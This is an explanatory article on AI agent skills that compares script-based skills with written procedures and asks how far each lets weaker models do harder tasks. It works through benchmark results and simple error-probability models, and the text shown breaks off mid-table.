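# Scripts or written procedures: which kind of agent skill lets weaker AI models do harder tasks

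## Scripts, written procedures and capability floors

An agent skill is a package of reusable know-how that an AI model loads when a task needs it. The model acts as an agent, reading files and issuing commands in a loop until the job is done. The software around the model, called the harness, passes it inputs, runs its commands and controls when the loop ends. A skill is separate from the model's weights (the numbers set during training), so people can write, copy or edit one without training anything.

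Skills come in two basic forms. A script skill puts the hard steps into program code, and the model only has to call that code with the right inputs. A written skill gives instructions in ordinary language, which the model has to interpret and carry out itself. The difference matters most for weaker models. If a skill lets a small, freely available model do a task that only the strongest models could do before, whether bookkeeping or a dangerous procedure, then restrictions on the strongest models protect less than they seem to.

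*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a skill as S = (C, π, T, R). C is a test of whether the skill applies to the situation. π is the policy, which turns what the agent observes into actions. T is a test for when to stop, and R is the interface, which consists of a name, the inputs and the outputs. The definition doesn't specify what form π takes, so a script skill and a written skill for the same task can share C, T and R and differ only in π. The survey distinguishes skills from tools, which are single operations such as a web search and involve no decisions, and from plans, which are used once and not kept.

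### The SKILL.md folder and how an agent loads it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed the common format for skills. It released the format as an open standard on December 18, 2025, according to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*. *Skillware* (Fan and Lan, 2026) lists Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw among the other products that can load such skills.

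A skill in this format is a folder. It must contain a SKILL.md file with a short header followed by instructions. The header must include a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024 characters that says what the skill does and when to use it. Optional subfolders hold scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates.

*How to add skills support to your agent*, part of the documentation for the Agent Skills standard, describes three stages of loading. When a session starts, the harness shows the model the name and description of every installed skill, which take up 50 to 100 tokens per skill (tokens are the word fragments in which models read text). If the model matches a task to a description, it reads the body of that skill's SKILL.md, which should stay under 5,000 tokens. It opens the bundled files only when the instructions refer to them. This saves room in the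 context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. It also makes the description very important, because the model has almost no other information about the skill in the first stage.

Scripts and reference documents are both used only at the third stage, but the model reads the documents and runs the scripts. To run a script, it issues a command such as `python scripts/fill_form.py`, and the harness executes the command and returns the printed output. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* explains that the code itself never enters the context window. The model may see only "Validation passed" or an error message. A weak model can therefore run a long program that it could neither write nor follow.

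This works only if the script suits the agent running it. The Agent Skills documentation warns against scripts that pause for typed input, since an agent cannot respond and the script will hang. It also recommends error messages that list the accepted values, because the model bases its next attempt on those messages.

### One task in both forms

Suppose a small firm wants to reconcile a spreadsheet of its payments with the bank's spreadsheet for the same month. It wants to know which payments appear in only one of them and which appear in both with different amounts. The rows do not match exactly. For example, the ledger has 4,310.00 on March 3 under "INV-2207", and the bank has -4310 on March 5 under "Transfer 2207".

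The written skill is a one-page procedure for the model to follow. The model first finds the date, reference and amount columns in each file and puts dates and amounts into one format. It then matches rows by reference number or, where there is none, matches equal amounts no more than three days apart. Next, it looks for single transfers that cover several invoices and lists whatever remains. Finally, it confirms that every row is in exactly one group and that the totals agree.

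A bookkeeper could work from this page, and a model could do so in two ways. It can compare the rows itself, in text, but over several hundred rows this makes mistakes likely and takes a lot of computation. Anthropic similarly notes that a model uses far more computation to produce a sorted list token by token than an ordinary sorting program does. Or the model can write its own program, but then the output is only as reliable as the code it writes. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of 163 research skills, notes this limit for any skill made of documentation alone.

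The script skill has the same description, and its SKILL.md contains little more than one command:

`python scripts/reconcile.py --ledger ledger.csv --bank bank.csv --days 3`

The program's author has already tested it on pairs of files with known answers. It prints counts, such as 371 matches, 6 payments only in the ledger and 2 only in the bank's file. If the bank's file has no column with the expected name, the program stops and prints the column names it found.

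| | With a page of instructions | With a tested script |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides | whether the skill fits the task; which columns correspond; what counts as a match in unclear cases; whether to work by hand or write a program | whether the skill fits the task; which two files to pass; which column to name if the script cannot find one |
| The model computes | format conversions, row comparisons, sums for combined transfers, totals (or a program that does all this) | nothing |
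| The model checks | that no row is missing or appears twice; that the totals agree; that any program it wrote is correct | that the script finished without an error; that the result makes sense for these files |

The work left in the right-hand column can still be too hard for a model. If half the payments are in another currency and the script's author didn't plan for that, the script may match the wrong rows without raising an error, and the model has to detect the mistake. Jiang and colleagues write that code gives the same output for the same inputs and developers can test it, but it breaks when the formats or services around it change. They describe text as easy to write and read through, but ambiguous and impossible to verify with ordinary software tests. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) rates skills in general as only partly verifiable before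 use, unlike fixed workflows and single tools.

### Mixed skills

Few skill authors have to choose between scripts and written instructions. Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices* ranks the options by how much freedom they give the model. Text instructions give the most and suit work like code review, where several approaches are valid. Scripts with adjustable parameters give less. A fixed command that the model must not alter gives the least and suits fragile operations like a database migration. A single skill can use all three. Anthropic's example for filling in a PDF form has five steps, four of which run scripts to extract the fields, validate the entries, fill the form and verify the output. The model has to work out which value belongs in which field and fix whatever the validator rejects.

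Few public skills include scripts, which seems at first to contradict the idea that mixing is normal. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) found bundled scripts in only 11.5% of 31,132 skills from two marketplaces. Fan and Lan found a path into a folder of scripts, references or assets in about 23.2% of 138,133 SKILL.md files, a figure that includes skills whose only extra files are documents. The research library is the exception, as 105 of its 163 skills have files in the scripts folder. Its maintainers require a test suite for every skill with scripts.

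But these counts miss code that a skill uses without containing it. Among skills for software engineering, *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that 13.6% package code and 79.3% have commands in their instructions. A command can start a program already on the machine or fetch a published one, so that the hard step runs in code somebody else wrote. For a weak model, a text file that amounts to "run this well-known program with these options" is closer to a script skill than to the page of bookkeeping advice above. The two forms therefore differ by degree, and which steps run in code and which the model must do itself is a better guide to the difference than the presence of a scripts folder.

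### Capability floors, substitutes and amplifiers

The capability floor of a task is the weakest model that reaches a stated success rate on it, with a given skill or without one. Say the firm needs 90% of its monthly reconciliations to be right, and only a large model reaches that rate without a skill. If a small model reaches it with the script, the script has lowered the floor to the small model.

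A skill that does this is a substitute for ability the model lacks. An amplifier helps most where the model is already able, so it leaves the floor where it was or widens the gap between models. The same page of instructions could be either. It may be enough if the small model failed because it did not know that one transfer can cover several invoices. If the model failed because it loses track after fifty rows, the page will help a better model more.

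There is some evidence that text can make up for missing knowledge. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026) gave five models written skill files for customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. When the agents had exactly the policy documents they needed, the files made no difference or did harm on four of the five models. When the agents depended on an imperfect search for those documents, the files made no difference or helped on four of the five. Lim and colleagues conclude that the files substitute for information the agent lacks. Unlike a script, however, a written file cannot also substitute for skill in execution.

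### How to measure the effect of a skill

Most studies compare pass rates, meaning the share of tasks or attempts that a benchmark's checker accepts. The simplest measure is the gain in percentage points, the pass rate with the skill minus the pass rate without it. Normalized gain divides this by the room for improvement:

g = (pass rate with skill − pass rate without) / (1 − pass rate without)

The two can rank a weak and a strong model in opposite order, as they do for two models that Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, ran in the same harness:

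| Model | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 | 16.8 / 81.9 = 20.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 | 15.8 / 48.5 = 32.6% |

The weaker model, MiniMax M2.7, gained slightly more points from skills than GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.5 had a much higher normalized gain, because skills eliminated a third of its failures and only a fifth of MiniMax M2.7's. Neither measure gives the capability floor, which depends on the passing score. If the whole benchmark counts as a single task with a passing score of 30%, MiniMax M2.7 fails without skills and passes with them, so skills lowered the floor for this pair. At 60%, neither model passes without skills, and only GPT-5.5 passes with them.

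The scoring rule can also change whether strong models appear to gain more from skills than weak ones. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 842 tasks, each with a list of requirements. Under strict scoring, where a task counts only if the agent meets every requirement on the finished work, skills raised Claude Opus 4.8 from 21.7% to 40.9% and the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 from 6.8% to 12.6%. Under loose scoring, which gives credit for each requirement separately, the gains were 5.9 and 5.7 points. *SkillForgeBench* interprets the strict results as evidence that skills mainly amplify strong models.

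Part of that gap may come from strict scoring itself. If a task has five independent requirements and the model meets each at its loose rate, its strict pass rate is the loose rate to the fifth power. Haiku's improvement from 64.3% to 70.0% then becomes a rise from 11% to 17%, while Opus's improvement from 79.8% to 85.7% becomes a rise from 32% to 46%. Nearly equal gains per requirement produce strict gains of 6 points for Haiku and 14 for Opus. The actual strict gains differ by more than this, so scoring does not explain the whole gap, but the "amplifier" effect may come partly from the scoring as well as from the skill. Strict scoring is still the relevant measure for a procedure that fails when any one step fails. In contrast, *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) found larger relative gains for the smaller models within a family, though some models barely benefited.

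### Who wrote the skill, who runs it, and who found it

Studies of skills also differ in ways unrelated to whether the skills are text or code, and readers can easily mistake these differences for an effect of the skill's form.

Who writes a skill can affect how well it works. In SkillsBench, curated skills raised the pass rates of three agents by 18 to 25 points, while skills that the same agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 8 to 12. A written skill that fails may just be badly written. The author can also be a stronger model than the one doing the task. In skill compilation, for example, a strong model usually turns a written skill into a program once so that other models can run it.

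A skill's results also depend on the model that runs it. Anthropic advises skill authors to test a skill on every model they plan to use. Tests on Haiku, a small model, check whether the skill gives enough guidance, and tests on Opus, a large one, check whether it over-explains. Instructions that work perfectly for Opus may need more detail for Haiku. An experiment with only one model therefore cannot show whether a poor result comes from the skill or the model.

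Results also depend on whether the experimenter picked the skill for the task or the agent had to find it. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, reports a test in which agents chose the right skill 96 to 98% of the time from libraries of 16 to 32 skills, but only 64% from a library of 256. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), results fell when agents had to choose which of the supplied skills to load. They fell further, to 40.1% for Claude and 33.5% for Kimi, when the agents had to search a collection of 34,000 skills.

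Loading the whole skill library into context does not solve the problem of choosing the right skill. Web agents in *EconSkills* (2026) solved 28.1% of 360 tasks with no skill, 28.3% with five retrieved skills and 11.4% with the whole library in context. The five retrieved skills raised success from 44% to 48% on tasks from families that the library covered, but on the remaining tasks every way of supplying skills did worse than supplying none. An experiment that gives a weak model the right skill leaves out this difficulty. Script skills don't avoid it, because the model chooses them from the same kind of short description as written ones.

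## The theoretical case: which steps a script takes over from the model

Once an agent has found the right skill for its task, a script should in theory help a weak model more than written instructions when the procedure is long. If one wrong step spoils the result, every step left to the model is another chance to fail, and a script takes over many of those steps.

### A procedure with 20 steps

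In this made-up example, a procedure has 20 steps, and a model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others. With a written skill, the model does every step itself, so it succeeds with probability q^20. A weak model with q = 0.90 would succeed 12% of the time, and a strong model with q = 0.99 would succeed 82% of the time.

Now suppose a script does 15 of the steps in a single call. The model can still get the call wrong, for example by passing the wrong file, so we assume the weak model gets it right 95% of the time and the strong model 99%. The model must still do the other five steps itself, so its chance of success is c × q^5, where c is the chance of a correct call.

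| | Weak model | Strong model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written skill | 12% | 82% | 70 points |
| Script skill | 56% | 94% | 38 points |

The script adds 44 points for the weak model and 12 for the strong one. The strong model benefits more in normalized gain, the share of failures eliminated, which is two thirds for the strong model and half for the weak one. The script also lets a less capable model succeed half the time. With the written skill, that success rate requires a q of about 0.966, or errors on no more than 3.4% of the model's steps. With the script, and a call that works 95% of the time, it requires only 0.880, so the model can make errors on 12% of the steps it still does itself.

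Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive a formula from the same assumptions. A model with accuracy q on each step reaches success rate s on procedures of up to about ln(s) / ln(q) steps. At a success rate of 50%, the weak model can manage six steps and the strong one 68. The weak model can therefore manage five steps and a call to a script at that rate, although a twenty-step procedure is far beyond it.

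### When the script does not fit

A script may not suit the situation, as when the reconciliation program has to process payments in a currency its author didn't plan for. Misfit is the probability that this happens. We assume for now that written instructions always fit and that the weak model cannot repair a script that doesn't. A strong model might notice the problem, abandon the script and carry out all 20 steps itself.

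| Misfit | Weak model, no repair | Strong model, no repair | Strong model, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56% | 94% | 94% |
| 30% | 39% | 66% | 90% |
| 50% | 28% | 47% | 88% |
| 78% | 12% | 21% | 85% |

The weak model does no better with the script than with the written skill once misfit reaches about 78%. A strong model that cannot repair the script reaches that point at 13%, because it has less to gain from the script. If it can repair the script, it never falls below the 82% it gets with the written skill.

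However, the script stops lowering the capability floor well before misfit reaches 78%. At 37% misfit, a model that cannot repair the script needs q = 0.966 to succeed half the time, the same as without the script. Above about 47% misfit, such a model succeeds less than half the time even if it makes no mistakes on its own steps.

Written instructions can handle some cases their writer did not foresee, because the reader can adapt them. In a web example from Jiang and colleagues, an instruction to fill in the departure field still works after the page is redesigned, but code that clicks the element named "departure-input" fails once that name changes. Similarly, a bookkeeper following written instructions would notice that one file is in euros and the other in dollars, and convert them. But this flexibility depends on the reader, who must also supply any know-how the instructions leave out.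 A weak model given the same page may not think to convert the currencies.

### Unequal steps

The calculation treats all steps as equally hard, but if they differ, it matters which ones the script takes over. Suppose the weak model gets 15 of the steps right 99% of the time and the other five only 68% of the time. With the written skill it succeeds 13% of the time, about as often as before. A script that takes over the 15 easy steps raises this to only 14%, while one that takes over the five hard steps and ten of the easy ones raises it to 90%. Both scripts replace 15 steps, so the share of a procedure that runs in code is a poor guide to whether the skill lets weaker models do the task.

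Steps that are hard for a model can be easy for a person. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each. Each turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models had the complete plan and all the knowledge they needed, which is the most a written procedure can provide. All but the two smallest models almost always got the first turn right. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs, and smaller models failed sooner. A few lines of code would keep the total without error.

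This task was artificial, and the models in that test had to answer without reasoning in writing first. When Sinha and colleagues let 2025 models reason and put many additions into one turn, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro could handle 120. A model that counts as weak today may also be very reliable at steps like these, in which case a script for them would add little.

### Errors that lead to more errors

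The formula also assumes that a mistake on one step doesn't affect the next. Sinha and colleagues tested this by replacing some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and this was true of larger models too. Qwen3 models trained to reason before each answer did not show this effect. A script should help the affected models more than the formula predicts, because it removes steps whose errors would have made later errors more likely.

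Evidence from more realistic tasks is mixed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares short tasks with tasks about four times as long. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the short tasks but only 22.2% of the long ones, below the 33.0% expected if errors were independent. The average over all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, which is higher than the 34% or so that the same calculation gives.

Differences between tasks make such figures hard to interpret. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent faces a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. He later concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on. Zhao proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that success rates plotted against task length cannot show whether the risk is constant or declines within a task. If every task has a constant risk but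 some tasks are riskier than others, the successes at long lengths come mostly from the less risky tasks, so the average risk appears to decline.

A model that repeats a task tends to get the same result each time. Zhao cites an analysis of data from METR, an independent evaluator, in which the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. An average success rate of 12% may therefore describe a model that nearly always completes one in eight procedures and almost never completes the rest. A script helps with the rest only if it covers the step where the model fails.

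### Recovery from mistakes

Models can also catch their own mistakes, but the formula assumes they never do. If the weak model fixed half of its errors on individual steps, it would succeed 36% of the time with the written skill and 74% with the script. The script would then add 38 percentage points instead of 44.

Recovering from errors matters more in long procedures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a probability model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error or permanently failed. Each step has a 3% chance of contaminating a clean run and a 5% chance of making a contaminated run fail permanently. Without recovery, about 10% of runs have not failed after 100 steps. If each step also has a 25% chance of repairing a contaminated run, that share rises to about 60%.

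Wang and colleagues' study of 95 failed runs by teams of agents suggests why real recovery rates may be low. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run ended, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. When agents did respond to a problem, they typically changed their next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem. The sample contains no successful runs, so it cannot show how often agents recover. An AI model annotated the runs, and the researchers do not report checking its annotations against those of humans.

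### What the model still has to do

The model still has to choose the script, supply its inputs, read its output and notice when something has gone wrong. At the extreme, it does little more than select parameters. Choosing a script gets harder as the library grows, as tests with large skill collections have shown. How hard the other jobs are depends heavily on whether a mistake produces an error message.

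*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 tasks in simulated environments, such as a file system and a travel booking service, with one fault introduced into most runs. The agents treated an explicit tool error as a problem 91.3% of the time, but a plausible wrong value only 58.8% of the time. They also reported problems in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked. Telling two of the models to check every result made no difference.

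Errors in a script's inputs may do little harm if the script rejects them clearly. After a tool refused a parameter name, agents reached the same end state as in a run without faults 59.2% of the time. This was within normal variation, since two runs without faults ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. When the tool disappeared, the figure dropped to 39.9%. A model that depends on a script may have no good alternative if it cannot run the script.

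Silent errors do more damage when the final answer depends on the wrong value. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had ten models continue partly finished e-commerce tasks from 167 points. At each point the record contained the correct value, a plausible wrong one or an explicit failure. The models completed 72 to 83% of tasks with the correct value, 51 to 56% after an explicit failure and only 28 to 40% with the wrong value. The models detected the wrong value and tried to address it in 21 to 34% of cases.

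These results weaken the assumption that strong models repair misfit and weak ones do not. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 kept just over half of their normal success rate after a silent error. Three smaller open models kept 39 to 43%, slightly more than most of the larger open models did. When a script fails silently, a strong model's results may be closer to the "no repair" column than to the "with repair" column.

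Errors were also easier to repair in this experiment than they would be with a script that doesn't fit the task, because the agents could call the original tool again and usually get the correct value. Agents that noticed a problem and called the tool again completed 65.5% of tasks, compared with 38.7% for those that noticed but didn't call it again. A script that cannot handle a second currency will make the same mistake every time, so the agent needs another method.

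The script's author can do part of this work in advance. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes a program that checks whether a tool's result violates an expected relationship, such as a physical limit, and then gives the agent a list of other tools that might help. Four models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families completed more tasks with it. Control experiments indicated that the benefit came from the list of tools, not from the explanation of what was wrong. Similarly, a reconciliation script could stop at an unknown currency and name a conversion script, so that a weak model would not have to notice the problem or work out a fix.

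### SkVM: fitting a skill to a weaker model

A single probability q doesn't show which kinds of steps a model fails on. In *SkVM*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) present a system that measures these weaknesses and changes a skill to suit the model. They call this compiling, which can include turning a written skill into a program, but much of the output is still text for the model to follow.

The researchers collected about 118,000 skills from two public libraries and focused on the 15,063 with more than 100 downloads. With help from an AI model, they broke down 50 representative skills into 19 basic abilities, or "primitive capabilities". Each had to be general enough to appear in many skills and concern correct form, not the quality of ideas or writing. They then checked the list against all 15,063 skills and added any missing capability that at least 1% of the skills needed. The final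 list has 26 capabilities and covers the requirements of 95% of the skills.

Each capability has several levels, as in these examples:

| Capability | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a procedure | 3 steps in order | 5 to 7 steps with branches | loops and verification |
| Running tools | a single command | options and relative file paths | chains of commands |
| Arithmetic | one operation | several steps | compound calculations |

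Chen and colleagues generated a set of small tests for each level. They revised the definitions if models passed a higher level but failed a lower one. The system tests each combination of model and harness once and stores the resulting profile. Profiling took 7 minutes and cost about 3 cents for Devstral Small, and took 31 minutes and cost about 8 cents for Qwen3-30B.

Before a skill's first use, SkVM compares the skill's requirements with the model's profile. If the model falls slightly short, SkVM adds examples, makes instructions more explicit or tightens constraints. In one case, a skill for making presentations required level 2 in running tools, but the model had only level 1 because it could not work out relative file paths. SkVM replaced them with full paths. If the gap is too large, SkVM looks for another way to reach the same goal, such as SQL queries for a model that is weak at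 Python.

Unmodified skills lowered the score on 15% of tasks across eight models. The figure was 7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25% for Qwen3-30B. One presentation skill recommended PptxGenJS, a library for use inside JavaScript programs. Devstral Small repeatedly tried to run it as a command, although it had scored 95 out of 100 without the skill. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100 with the same skill. So written instructions can suffer from misfit too, contrary to the calculation's assumption, because they may not suit the model that reads them.

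On 118 tasks in three harnesses, SkVM raised completion rates by an average of 15.3%, and weaker models benefited most. Its adapted skills lowered scores on only 4.5% of tasks. Qwen3-30B did worse with the original skill than with no skill in 11 of 14 categories. Adapting the skills before use raised its average score by 88%, and after three rounds of revision based on failures, it had full scores in 10 categories. The revisions used tasks of the same type as the evaluation, though with different content, so the final scores partly reflect practice on that type.

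Chen and colleagues conclude that weaker models can handle the logic of most of these tasks but fail on details such as complex data formats and missing software. If so, adapting a written skill to a weaker model can let it do harder tasks. The 15.3% figure doesn't separate the effect of this adaptation from that of the code SkVM adds, so it doesn't show whether text or scripts helped more.

One part of the study does measure misfit and repair directly. When Chen and colleagues removed a software library that a skill needed, two Qwen models succeeded in only 33 to 67% of runs and generated two to four times as much text while trying workarounds that failed. Claude Opus 4.6 installed the library itself and succeeded every time, but generated 56 to 69% more text. SkVM can write a setup script that finds and installs missing software before the model starts. With such a script, the weaker models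 performed as well as with the library in place.

SkVM also turns recurring pieces of a skill into programs. About 75% of the skills contain code fragments whose structure stays the same while details such as a file name or city change. SkVM prepares a template for such a fragment and compares it with the code the model writes. After several matches in a row, SkVM fills in the template directly instead of having the model write the code. If the program fails, the model takes over again.

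This cut the time to extract data from PDF files from 10–15 seconds to less than 0.6 seconds. For weather forecasts, the model's code varied so much that it didn't match the template in any of eight attempts, so SkVM never made the switch. The test therefore covered only code that the model could already write consistently, and it measured speed, not whether a weaker model could complete more tasks.

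## Experiments that store the same skill as text and as code

Direct comparisons of the same skill stored as text and as code have given conflicting results, though in theory code should do better when the procedure is long. In 2025 code did better on a set of web tasks, and in 2026 text did better on average across 11 models and three benchmarks. In both experiments the models wrote their own skills from records of earlier tasks and then used them. Writing its own code tests a weak model differently from running a strong author's code, so these experiments can't establish whether scripts reduce how capable a model must be to do a task. They do show which properties of stored code help and which do harm.

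### A near tie in 2024

In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had a model extract common routines, such as searching for a product, from recorded web sessions. The model replaced specific values like "dry cat food" with placeholders and used the routines as context for later tasks. Each step normally included an action in code, such as a click on a numbered button. To compare code with text, the researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite these actions as sentences like "CLICK the submit button".

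The test used Mind2Web, a benchmark in which the model predicts each next action on a website. Both forms helped GPT-4, with little difference between them. It got 45.1% of steps right with routines written as code and 45.4% with text, compared with 36.2% for an earlier method without routines. It completed 4.8% of whole tasks with code and 3.6% with text.

GPT-4 could only read the code in that comparison. When Wang and colleagues also let it call each routine as a single action, it got 46.4% of steps right but completed only 3.6% of tasks. It called a routine in only 18.5% of tasks. One problem was that a fixed sequence of actions cannot adapt to what happens while it runs. On a flight-booking site, typing "New York" opens a list of nearby airports, and the routine has to pick one before the model has seen the list. The model cannot correct a wrong choice during the call.

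### Separating the test from the execution

Zora Zhiruo Wang, who led that study, also led *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), in which code did better than text. The paper used WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. Claude 3.5 Sonnet browsed the sites, judged whether it had succeeded and wrote the skills. The text agent used the method from *Agent Workflow Memory*, while the program agent could call its skills as actions.

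| | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 32.7% | 5.6 |
| Text skills | 36.3% | 5.9 |
| Program skills | 40.4% | 5.0 |

The paper's abstract gives the gains from programs as 23.5% over no skills and 11.3% over text skills. These are relative gains, since 40.4 is 23.5% more than 32.7 and 11.3% more than 36.3. In percentage points, the gains are 7.7 and 4.1.

However, the programs had passed a test that the text skills had not. After Claude judged a task successful, it wrote functions, such as `search_product`, from the recorded actions. It then rewrote the record to call these functions and deleted any ordinary actions after the last call. Without this deletion, a record ending in "send the answer 2 to the user" would produce the right answer even if the functions did nothing. The harness ran the shortened record on the website, and Claude had to finish the task from there.

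A function entered the library only if Claude judged the task complete, the run had called a new function, and every call to a new function had changed the page. New programs passed this test on 15.6% of turns. The text agent had no such test and added skills on 31.4% of turns.

Wang and colleagues then varied the testing and the form of the skills separately:

| Form of the skill | Tested? | What the agent does with it | Success rate |
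|---|---|---|---|
| Text | no | reads it | 32.6% |
| Program | yes | reads it | 36.4% |
| Text rewritten from a tested program | yes | reads it | 39.0% |
| Program | yes | calls it | 40.1% |

Tested text beat untested text by 6.4 points, and calling a tested program instead of reading the tested text added only 1.1 more. Most of the program's advantage over untested text therefore came from testing the skill rather than running it as code. Programs that the agent could only read did worse than text because the agent often tried to call them, which the harness did not allow.

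The table covers only the shopping website, so a difference of 1.1 points is fewer than nine tasks. Its first row is also odd, because the 32.6% for untested text is exactly what the agent scored on that website with no skills, while the text agent scored 34.8% there in the main experiment. If 34.8% is the right starting point, testing added 4.2 points and calling added 1.1, so testing helped more than calling with either starting point.

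The result for tested text also suggests that an author can improve a written skill by writing the procedure as a program, testing the program and translating it back into text. This tests the procedure, but not whether a particular model will follow it.

Running code may matter more on longer tasks. Wang and colleagues also wrote tasks with several parts and scored agents by the share of checkpoints they reached. Averaged over five websites, the agent reached 41% without skills, 59% with text and 80% with programs. To change a customer's billing and shipping addresses, it needed 4 steps with programs and 27 with text, and without skills it ran out of its 50 steps. These results fit the prediction that scripts help most with long procedures. But the text skills were again untested, so testing may explain part of the 21-point gap between text and programs.

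Some of the programs also worked on websites they were not written for. The search function from the simulated shop worked on the real Target site, but the sorting function failed because it chose from a drop-down menu and Target opens a sidebar. Claude usually recognized functions that didn't fit a site and rarely called them. On small sets of tasks, the program agent did better than the text agent on Target (90% against 80%) and Reddit (77% against 57%), but worse on Google Maps (93% against 100%).

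### Eleven models, with text ahead

A much larger comparison, *Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026), favored text. It tested 11 models, from the small Gemma-3-4B to Gemini-3.1-Pro, on 300 office tasks in OfficeBench, 92 data-science tasks in KramaBench and 417 tasks in AppWorld, which simulates nine apps.

The models wrote skills as they worked through the tasks. Before each new task, a search program added to the model's context up to five skills whose descriptions were similar to the task's. A text skill was a note describing the procedure and its pitfalls. A code skill was a Python function, with the pitfalls described in comments, that the model could both read and call.

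Feng and colleagues also varied how much each skill covered. One agent did each task in a single run and wrote one skill for the whole task. The other split the task into subtasks and wrote a skill for each. These are the average success rates:

| | No skills | Text skills | Code skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skill per task | 22.1% | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| One skill per subtask | 24.8% | 26.7% | 25.3% |

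Whole-task skills hurt performance whether they were stored as text or as code, while subtask skills helped in both forms. Text scored 2.9 points higher than code for whole tasks and 1.4 points higher for subtasks. When the experiment was repeated with four of the models and a different task order, text again scored higher for both whole tasks and subtasks.

The size of the skills (whole task or subtask) mattered more than their form (text or code). The whole-task agent was also tested with the subtask skills, to check that the skills and not the agent's design were the cause. Across two models, its success rate was on average 9.9 points higher than with its own skills.

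#### The collapse of GPT-OSS-120B

GPT-OSS-120B alone accounts for about half of text's lead over code on whole tasks. Without skills, it succeeded on 27.3% of AppWorld tasks. Whole-task text skills reduced this to 17.0%, and whole-task code skills reduced it to 1.0%. On OfficeBench, whole-task code skills reduced its success rate from 32.3% to 5.0%.

In 69% of the AppWorld tasks, the model called a retrieved function once and stopped within two steps. Without skills, it stopped that early in 0.2% of tasks. The function came from a different task, so one call rarely completed the new task. With subtask code, the model stopped early in 0.2% of tasks. Its success rate was 23.7%, fairly close to the 26.4% it reached without skills.

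Without GPT-OSS-120B, text's average lead over code on whole tasks shrinks from 2.9 to 1.7 points. GPT-OSS-120B's collapse shows how a script can fail even if the model calls it without an error, because the model still has to check whether the call achieved the goal. GPT-OSS-120B mostly did not check.

#### The smallest models

Code did not give the smallest models any consistent advantage:

| Model and benchmark | Whole task: none | Text | Code | Subtask: none | Text | Code |
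|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AppWorld | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, OfficeBench | 17.7% | 16.3% | 13.0% | 18.0% | 25.3% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, KramaBench | 8.3% | 12.3% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 15.1% | 11.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B, AppWorld | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, OfficeBench | 3.7% | 3.0% | 2.3% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B, KramaBench | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 2.2% |

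Most of these differences are too small to mean much, especially on KramaBench, which has 92 tasks. The clearest gain is on OfficeBench, where subtask text raised Qwen3-4B's score by 7.3 points. If the passing score there were 25%, the weakest Qwen3 model to pass without skills would be the 14B version. Text would lower this capability floor to the 4B version. Code would leave it at 14B, although the 8B version would fall only 0.3 points short of passing. Gemma-3-4B gained almost nothing from either form.

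Across all 11 models, success without skills did not predict whether text or code worked better. Text generally worked better, but Gemini-3.1-Pro, the strongest model, succeeded on 77.5% of AppWorld tasks with subtask code, 72.4% with text and 68.3% without skills.

### A score for how reusable a skill is

Feng and colleagues propose that a useful skill must closely match some real task and also be relevant to many tasks. They measure both with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compute how similar they are. The score has two parts:

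specificity = the probability that the skill's highest similarity to any task is at least the similarity between two random tasks

abstractness = exp(H) / N

utility = specificity × abstractness

N is the number of tasks. H is the entropy of the skill's similarities to those tasks, converted to shares that add up to 1. Entropy is highest when the shares are equal, so exp(H) is roughly the number of tasks the skill is relevant to.

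Suppose there are four tasks, and the similarities between the six possible pairs are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.55, 0.6 and 0.7. Three made-up skills would score as follows, using the paper's settings:

| Skill | Similarity to the four tasks | Specificity | Abstractness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
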